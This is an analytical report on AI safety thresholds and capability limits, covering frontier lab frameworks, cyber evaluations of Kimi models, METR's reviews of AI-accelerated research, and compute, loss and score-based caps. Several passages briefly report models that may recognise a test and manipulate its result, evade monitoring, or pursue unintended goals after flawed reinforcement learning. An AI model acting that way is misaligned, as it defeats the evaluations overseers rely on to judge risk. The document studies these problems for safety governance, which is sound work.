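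Tasks that developers have not trained on can help fill that gap. Cotra's games forecasts ruled out special training on the game, and she chose Slay the Spire 2 because the internet contains less advice about it than about the original. In one project with software built specially for the game, agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. A test like this measures how well a model learns something new, which matters for the small tasks that developers will never target. But it has to be replaced often, because players write guides and developers may start training on it.

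Putting a number on the gap between a benchmark and the job also helps. In early 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability on METR's scale before it could replace a company's programmers. In April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The size of the gap was his own judgement, but stating it let readers see how much the forecast depended on it.

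Records of real use can replace some of that judgement. OpenAI's agents had a horizon of about two and a half hours on tasks from the company's own researchers, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests. That 16-fold difference is four doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon on real research tasks would take about 14 months to reach today's benchmark level. If it grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, as Naam's comparison suggests, a fixed allowance for the lag will be too small, and the forecaster will need a separate trend for real work.

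## Safety thresholds for named dangerous capabilities

Misreading a spiky profile makes a forecaster get a date wrong, and it can also lead a safety team to release a dangerous model or hold back a fairly harmless one. Developers try to avoid such release mistakes by setting capability thresholds for particular dangers, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

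### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts from a threat, such as a person with little training making a biological weapon, and works out what a model would have to do to make that much more likely. Testing for that ability directly would be dangerous or illegal, so the developer chooses a safer proxy task that should require the same abilities and decides what result would be worrying. A model that reaches that result needs extra safeguards.

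The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then blocks dangerous requests with filters, controls who may bypass the filters, rewards outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model against theft. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for the whole project instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

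OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work the same way. OpenAI has a "high" level, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a "critical" level, at which it needs them during development too. DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and adds alert thresholds, test results meant to give warning before a model reaches one. The table paraphrases the lowest current or recent threshold for each danger.

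| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic training to make a catastrophic weapon | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyber | No threshold | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
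| AI research | Could replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's July version was the ninth in under three years, and OpenAI and DeepMind may have changed their levels since the dates in the table.

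The table defines thresholds almost entirely by what people could do with a model, rather than by test scores. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and relies instead on a reasoned case about the risk. Tests usually measure something narrower than the definition, so their results may not show whether a model meets it.

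### How a test can stop the wrong model

In a hypothetical example, a harmful task needs three skills, and an attempt succeeds only if the model performs all three correctly. The developer's test covers two of them, perhaps because no program can grade the third. The developer holds back any model that scores above 0.5.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 (untested) | Test score | True success rate |
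|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The developer stops Model A and releases Model B, even though B is more likely to complete the harmful task. Targeted training makes this mistake more likely because the skills it improves are also the easiest to test.

Lowering the threshold helps somewhat. The true rate is the test score multiplied by the success rate at Skill 3, so it can't exceed the test score. If the developer will accept a true rate of at most 0.2, a test-score threshold of 0.2 will hold back every dangerous model. It will also hold back Model A and any model that scores above 0.2 but has no ability at Skill 3.

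Even this guarantee fails once a person is involved. Suppose the person relies on either the model or themselves at each step, whichever is better.

| Who attempts the task | Without a model | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | – | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| A person with skills of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| A person with skills of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

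Model A is more dangerous when the user lacks the tested skills, so the test ranks the models correctly for that user. If the user lacks only Skill 3, Model B multiplies their chance of success by six, while Model A doubles it. With Model B, that user succeeds 49% of the time, which is higher than the model's test score of 0.36. A threshold therefore has to specify who is using the model, as Anthropic's biology thresholds do.

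Science tests have come close to producing a false alarm of this kind. The four-ability index implausibly ranked even 2023 models above human experts in science, so a developer that had set its threshold at expert level on that index would have had to treat every model since then as having crossed it.

Cyber tests show a similar gap between partial and complete success. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined in July Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. One of its tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks about known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It gives credit for milestones on the way to full control of the target. K3 scored 32% overall but never reached full control in 41 samples, whereas the most capable models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. Someone who saw only the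 32% could easily overestimate what K3 could do by itself.

K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, which also required full control of the target. Moonshot used different targets, gave the model a short hint, and allowed it three attempts. K3 would have crossed a 20% threshold for complete success on Moonshot's test but not on the governments' test.

### Whether hacking comes with coding

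Most developers don't try to build hacking tools, but their models can still cross a cyber threshold if hacking skill rises with general coding ability. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, offers some unusually direct evidence on this.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to the Kimi blog, it is K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. According to Maier's summary of the company's findings in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement-learning problems. Because it planned to publish the model's weights, which anyone could then download and modify, Moonshot removed both the security material and the security tasks but kept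 the ordinary coding tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's in-house test.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only 9.5 of the 57 points the model had gained since K3, or about a sixth. Measured in log-odds, which account for scores being capped at 100%, it undid a little over a quarter of the gain.

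Practice at ordinary coding probably explains much of the remaining gain, since finding a flaw in a program and fixing it require a similar understanding of the code. Other possible explanations are that the filter missed some security material, or that K3 learned a lot about software flaws in pretraining and became better at using that knowledge, much as the small Llama model became better at medical questions after training only on maths. In each case, a safety team has to repeat the cyber tests after any large improvement in coding, whatever was in the training data.

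In April 2026, Anthropic similarly said that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is weaker evidence than Moonshot's, because Anthropic did not publish a comparison with and without security data. Its statement is also consistent with the training having included some security exercises among many coding tasks. Maier similarly writes that nobody deliberately trained the Kimi model to hack, although its reinforcement-learning mix did contain security tasks.

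Hacking ability doesn't always keep pace with coding ability, however. The Decoder points out that the original K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on cyber tests. It suggests this may be because K3 learned largely from answers written by Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and little hacking. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, but that remains an allegation.

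If the explanation is right, general programming data left K3 well behind at hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the jump to 81% after Moonshot had removed the security data. The much larger amount of reinforcement learning in K3.1 Pro may explain the difference. K3.1 Pro's hacking still seems to lag behind its coding, since it comes within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Moonshot says it is still behind the best closed models at hacking. A coding score is therefore a reason to run a cyber test, but a poor substitute for one.

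Moonshot based its decision to release K3.1 Pro on a comparison with other models rather than a fixed threshold. Maier reports that the company wanted to avoid extending what attackers could already do, and argued that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard rises whenever the closed models improve. It also compares a model whose safeguards anyone can remove with models their owners still control. But holding K3.1 Pro back might have achieved little, since by Moonshot's count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the same tasks.

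### Doubling the pace of AI research

AI research is a targeted domain, so we would least expect tests to miss a strength there. Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field that could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. Its reasons are that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers, and that the field suits the models' strengths and is easier to assess than the rest. Choosing a field for the second reason makes sense if the aim is an early warning, but a spike in weapons research, for example, could go unnoticed if it did not show up in AI research first.

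Anthropic considers a model over the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. For example, if extra hardware and better algorithms each used to triple effective computing power every year, the total yearly gain was ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise it to 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that might not double progress. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, so a doubling caused by growth in staff or hardware doesn't count.

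In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the subject and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

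According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations were starting to saturate, which means that models score so close to the maximum that further improvement no longer registers. The risk of this is greatest in a targeted domain, where scores climb fastest. Anthropic still believed that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before.

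*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was to a factor of two. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

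*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's own assessment of the company, which followed and was published in November. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

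The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is within that range, so the choice of method can determine whether the estimate crosses it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic cut parts of METR's assessment, which the company said was to protect information that could help other AI developers.

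The limit to well-defined tasks matters as much as the range. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, while much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A doubling of the rate of progress on well-defined tasks can overstate or understate the acceleration elsewhere. In the small model of overstatement, which uses invented starting values, an index dominated by targeted domains rises by 13.6 points a year, and neglected domains rise by 8. Suppose that the index's rate doubles to 27.2. If more reinforcement learning caused the whole increase, the rate in neglected domains rises to 1.6 times its earlier level, or about 13 points a year. If better general training caused it, the rate there rises to 2.7 times its earlier level, or about 22 points a year.

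AP (2026) left out the qualification about the kind of task when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The weak judgement that METR found in its own tests that month is a reason to doubt that every part of research has sped up equally.

This threshold is defined by an outcome, a doubling in the rate of progress, so whether judgement has kept pace may matter less than it seems. If people supply the judgement and AI does everything else, the rate could double with models that nobody would trust to choose a research direction. That is a strength of Anthropic's definition compared with a test of separate skills. The drawback is that the outcome becomes visible only once the acceleration is under way. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes.

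METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had not declared the crossing when it happened, though the delay had apparently not yet put anyone in much danger.

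No outside party routinely checks such declarations. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR was not trying to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public risk report leaves out information a reader would need. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

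### The case for naming the dangers

Despite these problems, thresholds for particular dangers track the harm more closely than a limit on general ability could. The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro were trained on the same ordinary coding tasks, so an overall score would probably barely distinguish them, but one failed twice as many hacking tasks as the other. Safeguards can be equally specific. A company can block requests about weapons and leave the model available for homework and accounting, which makes an occasional false alarm easier to accept.

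A company can also write this kind of threshold long before any model comes near it. It is easier to agree on what would be alarming before a finished product is waiting for release. Rewriting the threshold later reduces this advantage, although some revisions are sensible. For example, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that "doubling" referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and in May it revised its definition for new biological weapons to match the threat better.

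The main objection to these thresholds is that developers have to think of a danger before they can set a threshold for it. Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, so even a very large spike in that ability would not by itself trigger the table's safeguards, though the company may deal with it under other policies. Morris and colleagues also warn that developers who look only for peaks in human abilities may overlook skills that people don't have. They suggest tracking how a model's overall unevenness changes from one generation to the next, because a sudden change could be an early sign of trouble even if nobody knows yet where the spike is.

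Tests can also underestimate a model when testers don't draw out its full ability. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the resulting risk was low. A model may also refuse a task it could do, so the British and American institutes switch off the safeguards of closed models during cyber tests. A newer worry, mentioned in Anthropic's current policy, is that models may increasingly be able to recognise a test and manipulate the result.

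Crossing a threshold does not necessarily lead a developer to pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the stricter recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Even a perfectly accurate test for dangerous capabilities would not settle whether a developer should pause alone.

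### Testing the whole task

The most direct way to fix the error with Models A and B is to test all the skills together. Cyber tests come closest to this, because attacking a simulated network harms nobody. UK AISI / CAISI used one called The Last Ones, an imitation company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

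If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 93% on each step to finish one attempt in ten, and about 99% to finish seven in ten. The two models would therefore differ by only six percentage points on a test of individual steps.

Simulations have gaps too. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off security alerts, and a route to the target that its designers built in. Success shows that a model could attack a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it initial access. A model would probably reach a threshold based on this test before it could successfully attack a well-defended bank, but the threshold might be about right for a small business.

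In biology, nobody can responsibly test the whole task, and checking even harmless stand-ins takes a laboratory. Trials with human users are the better option. Researchers randomly give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills. These trials measure how much a model helps a person with basic training, which is what Anthropic's lower biology threshold describes. They can also reveal effects that no test of the model alone would, as when GPT-4 made the management consultants worse at the brand strategy case.

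Such trials are slow and need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 430 people in each group. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and used five tasks. A large human trial won't fit into that time, so its results will normally describe an older model. A developer can still use those results to calibrate quicker tests, by checking which automated scores correlated with real help to people and setting the threshold on those scores.

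A safety margin can cover part of the remaining delay. Anthropic's policy states that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible for AI research. The size of the margin should depend on how fast capabilities in the domain are improving. Moonshot's hacking score rose from 33% with K3, released in July, to 81% with its next model, released in October, so a cyber threshold set 30 points above K3's score would have given no warning before the October release.

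## Safety limits based on computing power, pretraining loss or overall scores

A limit on a general measure of AI progress could catch dangers nobody had named in advance, if the measure rises whenever a model becomes more dangerous. Laws in Europe and California already use the computing power used in training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss. A capability index could also work.

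### Computing power

The EU AI Act gives developers extra duties if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, regulators presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws let developers exceed these thresholds but impose obligations when they do, which for large companies in California include publishing a safety framework.

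Both totals include post-training. SB 53's definition adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. The EU total is cumulative, and the Act's recitals give pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. Neither total includes the computing power a model uses to answer questions after release, even though longer thinking greatly improved o1's results in contest maths.

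*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate the total. The first multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the training time. For example, 3,200 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 90 days. The second uses a common rule of thumb that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

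If the developer then adds reinforcement learning that uses another 5% of compute, the total rises to 9.45 × 10^24, and the model stays under the threshold however much it has improved. A compute trigger measures only the compute used for reinforcement learning, which may have little to do with how much the model improves. The trigger would work better if reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pretraining, because a large reinforcement learning programme would then raise the total substantially.

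Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of those models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

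Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and would fall below the EU threshold after about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers fewer abilities over time unless regulators keep lowering it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has asked for a lower computing threshold for regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also says that a 10^26 threshold on its own failed to cover an incident that summer involving OpenAI and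 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's computing threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. This could cover a small model with a dangerous spike, but only if someone notices the spike first.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that most AI regulation assumes progress comes from scaling up pretraining, and that this assumption had become doubtful. Pretraining has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI. But if McCandlish is right that much of the recent progress came from algorithms, faster pretraining doesn't make computing power a better guide to ability.

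Compute limits could also apply to a whole company instead of a single model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which each developer logs all its computing work and caps the share used to improve capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Reinforcement learning would count towards the cap, as would experiments that never lead to a released model. A developer could still devote the whole 20% to one domain, though, so the cap would slow progress without preventing spikes.

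The cap also needs a definition of capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss any real capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think the basic logging scheme is too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

### Pretraining loss

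One clear advantage of pretraining loss over computing power is that a better training algorithm lowers the loss even if the developer uses no more chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers a loss limit to a compute limit for this reason, though he is not sure loss is exactly the right measure.

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities once loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he suspects nobody is testing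 for them yet.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI's models would enter Pachocki's window about five months after Astra. At the earlier rate, they would take almost three years. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than Astra, so the time left to agree on a limit may be shorter.

Pachocki himself named four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis for the AI Futures Project:

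- **Comparing companies.** Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 760, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.76, and one that splits it into 1,300 has 0.58. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared test text.
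- **Distance from practical tests.** A loss of 0.70 doesn't indicate whether a model can make a weapon or break into a bank. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.
- **Progress outside pretraining.** Reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.
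- **An unknown floor.** Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. A fall of 0.05 could be a small step or most of the distance left.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build the shared test. They are also not very worried about the second and fourth difficulties, which concern when to slow down, because they think developers should slow down now.

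Kaplan's main objection is the third difficulty. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his example of GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index. A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

He also argues that developers could easily worsen their measured loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. For a subtler version, suppose OpenAI trained Astra to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test text, and on which its loss would otherwise be average. Its measured loss would rise by about 0.13, to 0.89, almost as high as o3's. An auditor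 who read the training code would probably catch this, but could find it harder to judge an unusual tokenizer or training objective.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

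The small model of overstatement suggests that a cap could also make capability profiles spikier. Suppose, using the model's starting values, that a cap on loss stops all general progress and developers respond by raising the direct gain from reinforcement learning from 10 points a year to 15. Targeted domains still gain 15 points a year, but the others gain 4.5 instead of 8. The index slows only from 13.6 points a year to 12.9. If hacking improves along with code, the cap would do little to delay it. This calculation assumes that reinforcement learning can keep adding gains after the pretrained model stops improving, which is uncertain.

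Larsen and colleagues had considered much the same problems two days before Kaplan's article. If post-training alone produces superhuman AI researchers, those AIs could build smarter systems despite the cap. But Larsen and colleagues think this makes the cap incomplete rather than harmful, because once companies had accepted one shared limit, they could extend it to other kinds of training and close loopholes as they found them.

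They worry more about what they call overhang. Under a cap, developers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in larger training runs. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a one-year cap would let a sixfold efficiency gain build up, which developers could use as soon as the cap ended or someone could steal. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raises this concern. Larsen and colleagues answer that a temporary delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They strongly prefer a cap that also restricts the search for better pretraining algorithms.

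The case for a loss cap therefore depends largely on what companies would add to it later. On its own, the cap limits pretraining, which improves capabilities most broadly, but doesn't limit targeted post-training.

### Overall scores

Developers can measure an overall score on the finished model, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. But low scores in other domains can hide a high score in one. If the limit is 60 on the plain average of three abilities, and the danger threshold for hacking is 100, a model that scores 100 on hacking and 25 on each of the other two reaches the danger threshold but averages only 50, which is within the limit.

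| Model | Office work | Maths | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model D | 20 | 20 | 110 | 50 |
| Model E | 50 | 100 | 45 | 65 |

Models C and D have the same average score, but only D is past the danger threshold. D's hacking score could rise by another 30 points before its average reached the limit of 60. The limit stops Model E instead, because E is good at maths. With 40 equally weighted abilities, a 60-point rise in one would raise the average by only 1.5 points.

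A real capability index has the same problem as a plain average, though it is calculated differently. Ho and colleagues' method estimates the single ability that best fits all of a model's scores, so it treats one surprisingly high result mostly as an error in the fit. A benchmark's maximum score also limits how large the spike can appear.

The index's weighting towards maths and code adds a second error. In the small model, a limit set 40 points above today's index would take effect after about three years, when neglected domains would have gained only about 24 points. That would be too early for a danger that depends on neglected skills, and the limit might never take effect for a danger that comes from one skill the index barely covers.

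Giving high scores more weight would help, and Fourati's generalised mean does this when the exponent is high. With an exponent of 4, Model C still scores 50, but D scores 84 and E scores 78. D, the most dangerous model, now comes first, though E still gets a high score for harmless maths. This approach also needs a point to mean the same thing in every domain, which isn't the case in current indices.

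Developers now want high benchmark scores, but near a safety limit they would want low ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes on Anthropic's use of the method, a model's score can be calculated from any subset of the benchmarks. A rule would have to specify which benchmarks to use, or a developer could leave out the ones its model does best on.

### What each limit would miss

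The table compares the general limits with thresholds for named dangers.

| Limit | What it could miss | What could trigger it needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cheap reinforcement learning, better algorithms, longer thinking time | A large but inefficient model |
| Pretraining loss | Gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking time | A well-pretrained model with little later training |
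| Overall score | A spike in a domain with few benchmarks | A harmless spike in a heavily tested domain |
| Threshold for a named danger | A danger nobody named, or a skill the test leaves out | A model that is good only at the tested skills |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test of these limits because it is K3 with much more post-training. A loss limit that allowed K3 would also have allowed K3.1 Pro, since both presumably share the same pretrained model. A compute limit would have applied only if the extra training pushed the total above the threshold. An overall score would have risen, but it would not have shown how much of the rise was in hacking. Moonshot's hacking test showed the change in hacking ability directly.

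A domain threshold has also helped to slow reinforcement learning. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cyberattacks. The threshold alone may not have led to these delays, but a cap on pretraining loss would not have applied to this training.

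According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan proposes that developers track pretraining loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the finished model would fix the mistake with GPT-4.5 and o3. Evading monitoring is a specific danger, so the proposal already combines general and specific limits.

But the list doesn't include hacking or biological weapons, and a spike like Kimi's could still get past it if developers dropped their existing thresholds. The speed of AI research is also hard to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed. Adding a compute limit to a loss limit would do little about spikes, because reinforcement learning that uses little compute can stay within both limits.

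Somebody also has to check whichever measure is used. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had kept to a limit. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, the evaluators could look for doctored losses, missing benchmarks, and spikes that a published average would hide.
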